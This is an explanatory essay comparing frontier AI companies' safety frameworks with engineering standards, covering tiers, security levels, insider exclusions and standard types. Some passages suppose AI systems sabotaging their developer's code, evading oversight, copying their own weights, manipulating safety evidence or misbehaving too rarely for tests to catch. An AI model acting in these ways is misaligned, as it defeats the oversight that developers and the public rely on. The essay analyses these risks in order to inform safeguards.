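Engineers sometimes avoid the problem by putting a simple protection outside the AI. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor for self-driving cars that checks the AI's output against formal rules and puts the car into a safe state if the output breaks them. The safety argument then depends on the monitor, which engineers can verify. This could help with AI containment, where a rule such as "no connections to the internet" is easy to state and check, although a model with hacking skills can defeat a sandbox, as the Hugging Face breach showed. It helps less with misuse. Nobody can write a formal rule that separates dangerous biology from useful biology, so companies use another learned model as the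 filter, and that model has the same problem.

Formal standards are only beginning to cover AI in safety systems. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) summarises guidance from IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which grades AI by its role in a safety system and by whether existing techniques are enough to develop and review it. Engineers can use the usual methods when the AI is fully separated from the safety function. Class III is for AI for which existing techniques are not enough, and a frontier model would probably belong there. A fuller specification is still in development.

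*Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (2026) takes a more modest approach for engineering firms that use language models. It grades each use by how much damage a wrong answer could do and how easily a person could step in, much as car safety standards consider the driver's ability to keep control. This carries over well because the grade, like a biosafety level, applies to an activity, so the same model can need different protection in different jobs.

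### Do AI frameworks fall short of mature industries?

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that AI safety frameworks fail by the standards of other industries. It reviews OpenAI's framework of December 2023 and four others from early 2025. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, who wrote the paper, are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to end in disaster by default, but they speak for themselves and not for MIRI.

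Collman and colleagues mainly object that AI companies guard only against dangers they have thought of, while mature industries assume they have missed some. Oil companies investigate accidents and near misses partly to identify unknown risks and document them, each with a mitigation plan or a manager's explicit acceptance. Nuclear plants have enough redundancy to recover from several unprecedented failures at once. None of the five AI frameworks sets out a way to estimate the chance that a test misses a dangerous ability, that a safeguard fails, or that harm occurs anyway. Collman and colleagues want companies to publish such estimates, along with the residual risk they will accept, even if the first estimates are guesses.

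OpenAI and Anthropic have replaced the versions the review covers, so parts of it are out of date, but the complaint about missing numbers still applies to both.

One objection to numerical risk estimates is that they give false comfort when there is no data behind them. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods to struggle with frontier AI, and note that safety engineers also accept qualitative arguments. Collman and colleagues cite NASA as an organisation that publishes its estimates of catastrophic failure, but NASA's history offers evidence both for and against relying on numbers. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, some managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The managers' estimate was badly wrong, but because it was a number, investigators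 could show how wrong it was. They could not have done so if the managers had only called the risk "low".

For software, IEC sets a numerical target that nobody can fully verify, but the target still determines how rigorous the work must be and rules out some designs from the start. An AI company could make the same compromise by publishing its target failure rate and admitting how weak its evidence is.

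In a memo hosted by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ziosi and colleagues compared five company frameworks with international risk management standards and reached a milder verdict than the MIRI researchers. The standards require an organisation to justify its choice of safeguards, plan how to put them in place, check that they work, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and add more safeguards if it is not. The frameworks list many possible safeguards but, with the partial exception of OpenAI's, rarely explain how the company will implement them. It is also unclear whether two companies' tiers, or two tiers within one framework, stand for the same amount of risk, whereas SIL 3 means the same band of failure rates in any factory.

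One of those standards ranks protections by priority: an inherently safe design, then guards, then warnings to the user. AI companies rely heavily on guards. Feakins and colleagues make a related criticism of AI safety cases, which tend to argue that a finished model is safe because testers found no serious problem. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. For a language model, the equivalent would include choices about training data, although Feakins and colleagues doubt that such choices could completely remove weapons-related knowledge.

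The AI frameworks are also stronger than the general standards in some respects. They include early-warning tests that trigger deeper assessment, staged releases and filters against misuse, all of which are rare in the general standards. Those standards are often abstract, and ISO reviews its own only about every five years. Adopting their procedures would not be enough by itself. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites research on Japanese nuclear regulation before the 2011 Fukushima accident, when critical safety issues persisted even though operators and officials followed the formal procedures.

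## Fixed tiers or continuous scaling

In a *tiered* scheme, a developer prepares a few sets of safeguards and applies each one when a model reaches a threshold. Every model between two thresholds gets the same protection. In a *continuous* scheme, the developer adjusts protection whenever its estimate of the risk changes, so a slightly more dangerous model gets slightly stronger safeguards. OpenAI's High and Critical levels and Anthropic's ASLs are tiers, but both companies also adjust protection in ways a strictly tiered scheme would not allow.

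### What a flat tier leaves uncovered

In the invented example, 1,000 attackers a year each had a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding without AI, and the limit was 0.001 added successes a year. A model that multiplies each attacker's chance by k adds 0.001 × (k − 1) successes a year without safeguards. To stay within the limit, safeguards have to stop at least 1 − 1/(k − 1) of these added successes.

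A continuous scheme would apply this formula to every model. Suppose a tiered scheme instead requires safeguards to stop 99% for models from 100 up to 1,000 times the baseline, and 99.9% for models at 1,000 times or above.

| Chance of success, compared with no AI | Added successes a year, unprotected | Left over under the tiers | Share to stop under a continuous scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 0.099 | 0.001 | 99% |
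| 300 times | 0.299 | 0.003 | 99.67% |
| 500 times | 0.499 | 0.005 | 99.8% |
| 990 times | 0.989 | 0.0099 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 times (next tier) | 0.999 | 0.001 | 99.9% |

The model at 990 times leaves about ten times the risk accepted at the bottom of the tier. The model at 1,000 times is slightly more capable but exposes the public to one-tenth as much risk as the model at 990 times.

The developer could fix this by requiring 99.9% throughout the tier, but a model at 100 times uplift would then have a filter ten times tighter than it needs and refuse more legitimate requests. Narrower tiers reduce both errors. If each tier ends at double the uplift where it began, the uplift left after filtering is never more than about twice the limit, but getting from 100 to 1,000 takes four tiers instead of one.

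A large step also gives a developer a reason to stay just below it. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats a model that reaches none of its levels as an acceptable risk for further development and deployment. At OpenAI, a group of the company's leaders decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. With a release date approaching, such a group could interpret an ambiguous result generously without anyone lying. Some of this pressure is useful, since a developer that removes weapons knowledge from the training data to stay below the threshold has made a safer model. It does harm when the developer lowers the score without reducing the model's ability.

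### Why developers still use tiers

The continuous formula needs a value for k, which nobody can measure well. If tests can only place a model somewhere between 100 and 900 times the baseline, the required figure could be anywhere from 99% to 99.9%, and the developer can choose the one that suits it. A tier only requires a yes-or-no answer to a question the developer wrote down beforehand. An auditor can then check whether the developer applied the protection it promised, whereas under a continuous scheme the auditor would first have to redo the risk estimate. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) likewise describes two thresholds that "map to specific operational commitments".

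Tiers also suit safeguards that take months to build and can't be added in small increments for each new model, such as a security team on call all night. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before it formally finds that the model has done so. This is easier if staff already know what the next level requires. OpenAI also expects most releases to need few new safeguards, because they can reuse ones it tested for earlier models.

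Companies that describe their approach as flexible still tend to use cut-offs. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promises to adapt safeguards to each model's capabilities, surroundings and level of risk. But the monitoring rule in the same post applies to any model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, during training and tests that involve tools. Once OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, it extended the monitoring to all of Astra's tool use.

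OpenAI hopes to scale its safeguards more continuously later. It expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, so that its safeguards improve as its models do. This will work only if the defending models are trustworthy.

Google DeepMind uses both approaches. It sets fixed levels for the security of model weights, but for deployment its staff develop, test and revise safeguards for each use. This division is sensible because a company builds much of its security once for many models but can retune a filter for every release.

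### Matching safeguards to one capability at a time

A tier can also include measures that a particular threat does not call for. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger safeguards if a model could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic later concluded that this ability, at the level it had chosen, did not need ASL-3 protection. In October 2024 it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompted more testing and faster preparation but did not require the full set of ASL-3 measures.

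The same problem affected Anthropic's security standard. In 2025 the ASL-3 standard for protecting weights applied at both a weapons threshold and an automated-research threshold. Anthropic acknowledged that the main danger at the research threshold was sabotage by AI systems inside the company, which generally does not require stealing the weights.

OpenAI avoids some of this by attaching different safeguards to each ability and then choosing the details for each release. Staff list the plausible ways the harm could happen and pick safeguards against each one. For every safeguard, they also choose a measure of how well it works and a score it has to reach.

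Google DeepMind sets a separate security level for each capability, using a scale from the research organisation RAND that grades protection by the attackers it should withstand. It recommends an enhanced level 2 for models that could greatly help with biological or cyber attacks. A leaked biology model could do great damage, but Google DeepMind thinks the people it would help most are unlikely to have the skill to steal it. State hackers might want the cyber model, but defenders can adapt after a leak, so the company does not think stronger security is worth the harm to innovation. A model that has substantially sped up AI research gets level 3, and one that could replace any of the company's AI research teams gets level 4, because a thief could use it to build more powerful models.

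This removes some unnecessary measures, but a biology model just below its threshold still gets much less protection than one just above it, and the developer now has more thresholds to test for. Anthropic has also found that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", which counts against putting several abilities in one tier.

### Safety margins and lower levels

With a *safety margin*, the stronger safeguards start before a model reaches the threshold. If the margin in the invented example were threefold, the 99.9% requirement would begin when a model tests at 333 times the baseline. If the tests are accurate, the most capable model under the 99% requirement then leaves about three times the limit instead of ten. If the tests understate its ability by a factor of three, it leaves ten times the limit again.

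A margin also has to cover growth between tests. A developer that tests again after each fourfold increase could pass a threefold margin before the next test. Anthropic's first policy used a sixfold buffer in *effective compute*, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. The company dropped this figure in 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to determine the right size, and instead required staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from the threshold. This requirement reflected the uncertainty better, but it is harder for an outsider to check than a number.

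Google DeepMind sets *alert thresholds* to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress is too fast for the safety buffer, the company may test more often or move the threshold. It may also move the threshold if a model reaches it but turns out to be far from the critical level. That is reasonable after a false alarm, but it lets the company decide which alarms were false.

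An alert only warns that a threshold is near. In April 2026 Google DeepMind also added *Tracked Capability Levels*, which are lower thresholds with lighter safeguards of their own. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, which the company updated for the change, give their purpose as spotting "less extreme risks sooner". There are two so far:

- The weapons level covers models that help attackers with low to medium resources to do "significant but not severe harm".
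- The other covers models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out their significantly undermining human control.

At either level, Google DeepMind assesses the residual risk and adds safeguards if it finds the risk unacceptable, but it does not require the safety case that a model needs at a critical level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of GovAI, calls this good practice and wants other companies to consider it. The post also criticizes the framework for not explaining how "significant" harm differs from "severe" harm, which is the only difference between the two weapons levels. Adding a lower level makes the steps between levels smaller, but it also creates another threshold that people can dispute.

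Anthropic has considered something similar for automated research, where it says earlier or more measurable thresholds could trigger less demanding safeguards.

### Different safeguards for different users

A developer can also adjust protection by who is using the model. Suppose vetting keeps out 999 of the 1,000 attackers in the invented example, which reduces the risk as much as a 99.9% filter would. The remaining attacker could then use a model at 1,000 times the baseline with no filter, and the expected number of added successes would be 0.000999 a year, just within the limit.

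This is optimistic in two ways. First, an attacker who can get past the vetting is probably more skilled than average, and someone could steal a trusted user's account. Second, the limit applies to all users combined, so if a public version of the model already reaches it, adding the vetted version would bring the total to about twice the limit.

OpenAI calls this approach *trust-based access*. The measures it lists are identity checks, limits on how much each customer can use, special usage policies and gradual release to wider groups. It also suggests measuring how easily hired testers can open accounts undetected, since a ban does little if the banned person can return under another name.

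Anthropic's 2024 policy made a similar distinction. A system open to the general public had to withstand intensive attacks by testers. The company relied on access controls and monitoring for use by employees, safety testers and sufficiently trusted customers. Google DeepMind may skip its full capability assessment for a small release to trusted testers if its reviewers would accept the risk even for a model that had reached a critical level.

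Anthropic has since released one model under two names, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, with different safeguards, much like the invented virology model sold in two versions. OpenAI gives vetted users less restricted cyber capabilities than other users. Grading by user is especially useful in cybersecurity, because a defender trying to repair a program and an attacker trying to break into it may both ask the model to find the same flaw. The request alone gives a filter little basis for telling them apart, but the customer's identity and record may help.

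### Why OpenAI went from four levels to two

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, rated models low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or lower with its safeguards on, and could develop it further only if it rated high or lower. Low and medium ratings therefore had the same consequences. In April 2025 OpenAI removed both labels because they were "not operationally involved" in its work.

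OpenAI could also argue that models below High did not need the framework's safeguards. At the time, it said its tests had shown that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. The framework covers only severe harm, and OpenAI says its other safety measures deal with many smaller harms.

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) objects that the framework "encourages" the release of models with medium capabilities for severe harm. Its example is o1, which OpenAI released after rating it medium for persuasion. "Encourages" is too strong, because the framework only lets OpenAI's reviewers recommend no further action when tests show that a model is below High. OpenAI also released o1 under the old rules, whose four levels did not prevent the release.

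The public lost some information, since a change from low to medium had shown that a risk was growing. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that recent models had already reached medium for persuasion, a category OpenAI removed from the framework in the same update.

Fortune (2025) reported praise for the clearer risk categories. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was happy overall to see the update but objected that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose. Under version 2, a model fine-tuned from one below High ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless there is reason to expect a significant gain in ability. This rule is weak for models just below the High threshold, because a small gain could take them over it.

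The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises the concern that AI could make human hackers far more effective before it can automate their work, which is the capability that the High threshold in cybersecurity describes. The post also makes a good argument for lighter protection, which is that people will probably misuse a model on a small scale first, and the company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers once it notices the misuse. This argument is more convincing for hacking than for biological weapons, where the first successful attack could kill thousands, and it does not work once the weights are public.

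In the invented example, the position of the lowest threshold seems to matter more than the number of levels above it. If the scheme required nothing below 100 times the baseline, a model at 99 times would add 0.098 successes a year, which is 98 times the limit. The worst model in the tier above would add only ten times the limit after safeguards. If the scheme also required a light filter from 10 times the baseline, and the filter stopped 90% of the added successes, the model at 99 times would add about ten times the limit as well. Google DeepMind's tracked levels could serve as this lower threshold for the risks they cover, but version 2 of OpenAI's framework has no level below High.

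## Security standards and deployment standards

The filters in the invented example only affect people who use the model through its developer, so someone who steals the weights can avoid them. A user can also get past them with a jailbreak, without stealing anything. A dangerous ability can therefore cause harm through either use or theft, and most developers have separate safeguards for each. A *deployment standard* covers harm through use of the model, whether by customers or by the company's own staff. A *security standard* covers theft of the weights and tampering with them.

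Strong deployment safeguards don't make up for weak security, or the reverse. If a model's weights leak, people who download them can run the model without the company's filter, even if that filter stops 99.9% of attacks. Securing the weights, however well, doesn't prevent jailbreaks. A company can respond to a jailbreak by retraining the filter or withdrawing the product, but it can't recall stolen weights.

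### Five levels of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defines the five security levels (SLs) of the RAND scale that Google DeepMind uses.

| Level | Attacker that the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or go after easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking organisations |
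| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state hacking organisations |

The report's team found 38 ways to attack the weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could use each, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report. A thief needs only one of these to work, so a developer that wants to claim a security level has to block every attack that level's attacker could feasibly carry out.

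The measures needed for a level will probably grow over time. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with few resources more dangerous, so defences that would have stopped a criminal gang in 2024 may not stop the same gang once it has a strong hacking model.

The scale also covers only the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* proposes a separate five-level scale for the secret methods developers use to build their models, because a company could guard its weights well and still leak the knowledge of how to make them. Developers can't lock these methods away as a single file, and an employee can give some of them away in a short conversation.

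### What ASL-3 required

Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had to show that its ASL-3 deployment measures were robust to persistent attempts at misuse. Testers had to find that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to be able to consistently extract information that would greatly help them cause a catastrophe. Consistent access matters because, as experts told Anthropic, a weapons project takes a long time and many exchanges with the model. The measures were not meant to hide single facts such as the chemical formula of sarin.

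Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company put the layers of its 2024 plan into practice when it first applied the standard, as a precaution, to Claude Opus 4:

- **Classifiers.** Anthropic listed the uses it prohibited, those it might permit although they came close to the danger, and those that were clearly harmless. It generated sample conversations of each kind and trained the classifiers on them. At first they covered only biological weapons.
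- **Access controls.** Anthropic could withdraw a vetted customer's exemption from the filters if it suspected misuse.
- **Monitoring.** Besides the slower second check of conversations, outside firms watched public forums and black markets for jailbreaks.
- **Rapid response.** A language model could write many variations of a new jailbreak, which gave staff more examples for retraining the classifiers. Anthropic aimed to finish within days to weeks. In its research this worked well against similar attacks and less well against different ones.

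The security standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal the weights. It covered activists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, some employees, and state hackers who attack many targets at once. It excluded states that single out Anthropic, along with about ten other groups with the resources of a state. Anthropic excluded these attackers because further tests should confirm that the model would not make them much more dangerous.

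Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. Anyone who needed access to the weights had to log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access was temporary. Company computers would run only approved programs. Another control limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. In a hypothetical case where the files take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 10 megabytes a second, a thief would need more than two days to copy them, which would give the security team time to notice. Anthropic called its actual limits preliminary. About 5.2% of employees worked on security or related tasks, just above the bottom of the 5–10% range Anthropic had expected to need.

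### Matching the standard to the threat

The deployment standard is the main protection against a novice who wants a biological weapon. A novice is unlikely to be able to break into an AI company but can easily open an account and try a jailbreak found online. The security standard still matters, because someone more skilled could steal the model's weights and publish them.

If a state wants to steal a model's weights, the security standard is decisive because deployment safeguards don't protect a stolen copy. The state's engineers can remove the model's training to refuse, and the developer's classifiers run only on the developer's computers. ASL-3 did not require protection against states that target the company, because a model that helps students make a known weapon offers little to a government with its own laboratories. That reasoning fails for a model that can automate AI research,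 because a government might want such a model very much.

Neither standard neatly covers a model that sabotages its own developer. Suppose a company uses a model to write the code that trains its successor, and the model hides a flaw in the code. The model has misused access that the company gave it, without stealing anything or being tricked by a user. The deployment standard formally included use by employees, but the ASL-3 version was about people trying to extract dangerous help.

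In 2025 Anthropic added a third requirement for models that could do the work of an entry-level researcher. On top of ASL-3 security, it would write a case identifying the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them. Google DeepMind also separated this threat in version 2.0 of its framework, which pairs misuse with security levels in one table and covers deceptive models in another.

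The measures that help are mostly internal. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy recommends dividing up systems to limit what any model can reach, reviewing code, monitoring or restricting what models do inside the company, and collecting evidence that models lack the ability or tendency to commit sabotage. Some of this overlaps with ordinary security. A limit on outgoing data would also slow down a model that tried to copy its own weights elsewhere, and Anthropic plans to search its development logs for suspicious behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. It would use AI for that search, however, so it has to trust the model that does the checking. Version 3.4 warns that capable models might manipulate the evidence about their own safety.

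### The insider exclusion of May 2025

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it announced the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic narrowed the security standard. Under version 2.1, in force since March, Anthropic promised to mitigate "most insider risk" and excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Version 2.2 covered only "basic" insiders and excluded "sophisticated" ones, whether or not a state had compromised them.

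The labels "basic insider" and "sophisticated insider" describe an employee's access to systems that process the weights. A basic insider has no access, while a sophisticated insider has permanent access or can request it for a limited time. An engineer with no particular skill at theft could therefore count as sophisticated because the job involved working with the model.

Anthropic defended the change for the weapons threshold by arguing that jailbreaks mattered more than theft, and that the few employees who could steal the weights did not change the risk much. For the research threshold, it said the main threat was sabotage by AI systems.

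Greenblatt (2025) objected in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* the day after the announcement. He welcomed the new protections but accused Anthropic of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" to meet its own requirements. Anthropic had not said how many employees could get access or what counted as a system that processes weights. If nearly every way of working with a model counted, the exclusion could apply to much of the technical staff. He also doubted that a company could be well protected against organised crime while leaving these employees out, since criminals often hack an employee and use that person's access.

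The last objection is only partly right. The standard still covered criminal groups, so Anthropic had to stop an outsider who hijacked an engineer's account. The two-person approval rule makes such an attack harder, and it also hinders a dishonest engineer. Anthropic may therefore have had more protection against insiders than its policy required. But people outside the company could hold it only to the written standard, which no longer included that protection.

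The invented example gives a rough test of the argument about jailbreaks. Without safeguards, the first model in the example added 0.099 successful attacks a year among 1,000 attackers.

| Invented event | Added successes in the first year |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 attackers share a jailbreak for two weeks, until the company fixes it | 0.0038 |
| An employee steals the weights and sells them to one attacker | 0.0001 |
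| An employee steals the weights and publishes them | 0.099 |

If thieves keep the weights to themselves, Anthropic is right that jailbreaks matter more. If they publish the weights, one theft does as much harm in its first year as 26 of these two-week jailbreaks, and the harm continues afterwards. The comparison probably overstates the harm from jailbreaks, since a weapons project may need the model's help for longer than two weeks. Anthropic's argument therefore holds only if thefts that lead to publication are much rarer than serious jailbreaks. That is plausible, because its testers had already found a few potentially effective jailbreaks. Greenblatt thought the risk of a leak would grow as models became more valuable and gave people other reasons to steal them, but he had some sympathy for Anthropic's view of the weapons threshold.

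He disagreed more strongly about research. A model that can do a junior researcher's job could speed up AI development considerably, and a less careful company or a hostile government could use a stolen copy to do the same. The ASL-3 standard also had to be enough for every model up to the next threshold, which Anthropic set at roughly doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic explained that the threat came from sabotage, which is a good reason to add internal monitoring but does not show that theft of such a model would be harmless.

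The timing raised a separate suspicion that Anthropic had not met the old standard when its rules first required ASL-3 security for the new model. Greenblatt acknowledged innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to keep. He did not think a short period of weaker security for this model was a serious danger, but he worried that outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had complied. The company published the change with a comparison of the old and new texts, but neither shows what protection was in place before 14 May.

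### Google DeepMind's security levels

Google DeepMind (2025) describes its recommended security levels as the minimum that the whole field should apply, and says its own practice may exceed them in some respects. The levels make its choices easier to compare with Anthropic's, although the two companies define capabilities differently.

| Capability | Google DeepMind | Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic's industry recommendation, July 2026 |
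|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people to make known weapons | SL2 with additions | ASL-3, without insiders who can reach the weights | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Doing or speeding up some AI research | SL3 | ASL-3, without the same insiders | No separate threshold |
| Replacing research teams or greatly speeding up AI progress | SL4 | At least ASL-4, aimed at state attackers | Roughly SL4 |

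The additions in the first row date from April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that the company strengthened its security level for misuse with measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Anthropic had called most of the insider risk for this kind of threat insignificant. Google DeepMind's change suggests that this argument had not convinced the whole industry, but it does not prove Anthropic wrong. Google DeepMind also started from a lower level.

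For research capabilities, Google DeepMind's security levels rise with the model's value to a thief, whereas Anthropic's 2025 explanation focused on what the model might do while still inside the company. Both threats can exist at once, so a developer at this level needs strong security as well as internal monitoring.

### When the weights are public

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. This makes theft unnecessary and removes most deployment safeguards. The developer can run a classifier on its own website, but a user who runs the model on their own hardware can leave the classifier out. The developer also cannot monitor that user's conversations, cut off their access, or force an update when somebody finds a jailbreak.

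A model keeps its training to refuse dangerous requests when its weights are released, but users can undo that training by fine-tuning the model on their own examples. Anthropic accepted in 2025 that tests of its ASL-3 deployment measures might be difficult or impossible to pass if a company released the weights or let untrusted customers fine-tune a model without checks. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can at least filter the training examples and test the result, as Anthropic did under ASL-2.

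A model above the weapons threshold therefore probably could not meet ASL-3 if its weights were public. The main safeguard for an open model is a limit on what it can do, so the developer would have to either remove the dangerous ability before release, in a way that fine-tuning could not easily reverse, or keep the weights private.

Open models also weaken the case for guarding closed ones, because stealing Anthropic's model adds little risk if anyone can download an equally dangerous one. Version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protection and made the extra risk from Anthropic small. Greenblatt objected to this kind of argument because the policy was supposed to describe what would keep risk acceptable if every developer followed it. A company that lowers its standard because others have low standards also gives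 them a reason not to improve.

### The gap to SL4

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" at two thresholds. The first covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. The likely attacker is a team with recently trained scientists and millions of dollars, enough to fund a serious attempt to steal the model. The second covers automated research, where the attackers include the most capable states.

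At the research threshold, the recommendation also covers insiders, who were excluded in 2025. Even employees with the most access, up to the chief executive, should get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Employees often use internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product, and they might alter the model, so Anthropic recommends internal rules on use, with monitoring and controls that senior staff can't easily bypass.

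SL4 may still be too low for automated research. Anthropic wants a developer to show that theft would not make even groups backed by top-tier states much more dangerous. But SL4 defends against a state's routine operations. A government that saw AI research as decisive for its power could make this theft a top priority, and defending against that would require SL5. Anthropic partly allows for this by saying that security should match the strongest plausible attacker not bound by a credible safety agreement, which could be a leading state.

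An outsider has little reason to assume that any developer has reached SL4. In *Security*, a talk hosted by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, a speaker said that information about where the industry stands on the RAND scale is not public. The speaker also said that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops, which would be hard to reconcile with SL4. This is one person's account, and a company might have good reasons to keep strong defences secret.

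Anthropic's plans suggest that it had not reached SL4 by July 2026. For new weapons, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, a standard that did not cover states targeting the company. For automated research, it promises ambitious research projects into how it might defend itself against the world's best-resourced attackers, but it does not guarantee the level of safety they will achieve.

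Stronger security would slow the work it protects. A second person might have to inspect all the code that anyone runs on the weights, and staff might have to work without an internet connection. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it might eventually have to move its weights to networks cut off from the outside world, and that its limits on outgoing data were a step towards this. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has begun to set data-centre requirements for SL5, the level above SL4, that would also keep researchers productive. Nevo proposes a US national programme to reach SL5.

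## Prescribing measures or prescribing results

When Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", it specifies which attackers the developer should be able to stop and lets the developer choose the security measures. Other rules, called *prescriptive standards*, list the measures a company has to take. An *outcome-based standard* sets a result and lets the company choose the measures. An *argument-based standard* requires a convincing case that the risk is acceptable, and lets the company choose both the measures and much of the evidence.

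The rotating blade in IEC's guide shows how the three kinds of standard differ. Under a prescriptive standard, the factory would have to fit a certain cover and switch, and an inspector could check by looking. Under an outcome-based standard, the blade would have to stop within one second of somebody lifting the cover, and the inspector would have to time it. Under an argument-based standard, the factory would have to persuade the inspector that the blade was unlikely to injure anyone, so the inspector would need to understand the machine well enough to spot a bad argument.

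### How Anthropic's wording changed

Anthropic has used all three. Its first policy, in September 2023, set out specific technical and operational safeguards for each ASL. In October 2024 it rewrote the ASL-3 requirements to be "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused", so that it could change its safeguards as it learned more about the risks. The new text set an overall standard for deployment and another for security, with criteria for meeting them, such as whether attackers could consistently get dangerous help.

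The same update loosened the rules for testing capabilities. Anthropic dropped a rule about using 1% of computing power to draw out a model's abilities, and instead required testers to match the effort it expected from real attackers.

In 2026 Anthropic began recommending that developers make "a strong argument" that certain people will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it alone. Anthropic explains in an appendix that when it tried to define safeguards for future capabilities, it found a list of controls "overly rigid", and it preferred to describe what a developer should argue and which attackers the argument should cover.

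Parts of the old lists remain as suggestions. For known weapons, Anthropic says the argument will probably require restrictions on the model's behaviour or quick detection of misuse, as well as a strong case that jailbreaks cannot reliably get around these safeguards for long. It also expects precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control over software updates and outside applications.

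Anthropic admits that this flexibility means one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. It hopes to make the recommendations more specific over time, and thinks third parties should eventually decide which arguments are good enough.

Anthropic's own plan for known weapons is easier to check. It promises classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, so someone with access to both could compare how they hold up against the same attacks. A good result would show that protection had not weakened, but not that the first classifiers were strong enough. Anthropic also promises to keep its practices consistent with its Risk Reports or report any differences. Readers can therefore learn what protects today's models, but they have much less information for judging what would be adequate for the next ones.

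### OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize"

Before releasing a model at the High level, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, judges whether the safeguards meet this standard. It considers how capable the model is, how the harm could happen, how well the safeguards work and how much risk other companies' models already create. If the group is confident, it recommends release. Otherwise it can ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or a more limited release. OpenAI does not say how confident the group has to be or how much risk may remain.

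An appendix gives examples of what might persuade the group. For each plausible way in which a malicious user could cause severe harm, OpenAI would have to support at least one of these claims:

- Users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model.
- Monitors will stop them before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale.
- The people with access will not use the model that way.

The appendix also suggests things to measure, such as how much testers achieve with given resources, what share of harmful requests the monitors catch, and how long staff take to fix a new jailbreak. All of these could be expressed as numbers, but OpenAI leaves its staff to set the pass marks for each release. It also warns readers not to treat the examples as a checklist.

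OpenAI's security requirements mostly list measures, including multi-factor login, more than one person's approval for changes to critical infrastructure, security staff on call day and night, and independent audits. An auditor could confirm most of these in a few days. But a company could take every measure without knowing whether they would stop a criminal gang, because OpenAI does not name the attackers they should withstand.

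In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman calls OpenAI's High standard "super vague". He objects that its requirement, sufficiently minimizing the risk, would be right for a dangerous capability at any level, so it doesn't specify what the High level requires. He would like OpenAI to name the attackers it plans to stop and those it does not.

The objection needs a small correction, because a good outcome-based standard can use the same words at every level. In the invented example, the limit stayed the same, and the safeguards had to improve because the model became more dangerous. That worked because the limit was a number. OpenAI's standard gives no number, so nobody outside the company can work out what it requires.

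Stein-Perlman worries more about the safeguards against misaligned models. The evidence OpenAI suggests includes tests by people who try to provoke bad behaviour, and a lack of serious problems with earlier models. He points out that a model trying to cause a catastrophe could act so rarely that it behaved well in every test. If a model acted once in 10,000 opportunities, 1,000 tests would have about a one-in-ten chance of catching it.

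However, he does not want OpenAI to return to its 2023 framework. Under that framework, the company repeated its capability tests on a model with the safeguards switched on and compared the score with a limit. This was easier to check than the new standard, but it tested the safeguards only against someone who simply asks a dangerous question. Safeguards usually stop such a person, so a low score is little evidence that they would stop someone with a jailbreak. OpenAI now calls the method flawed.

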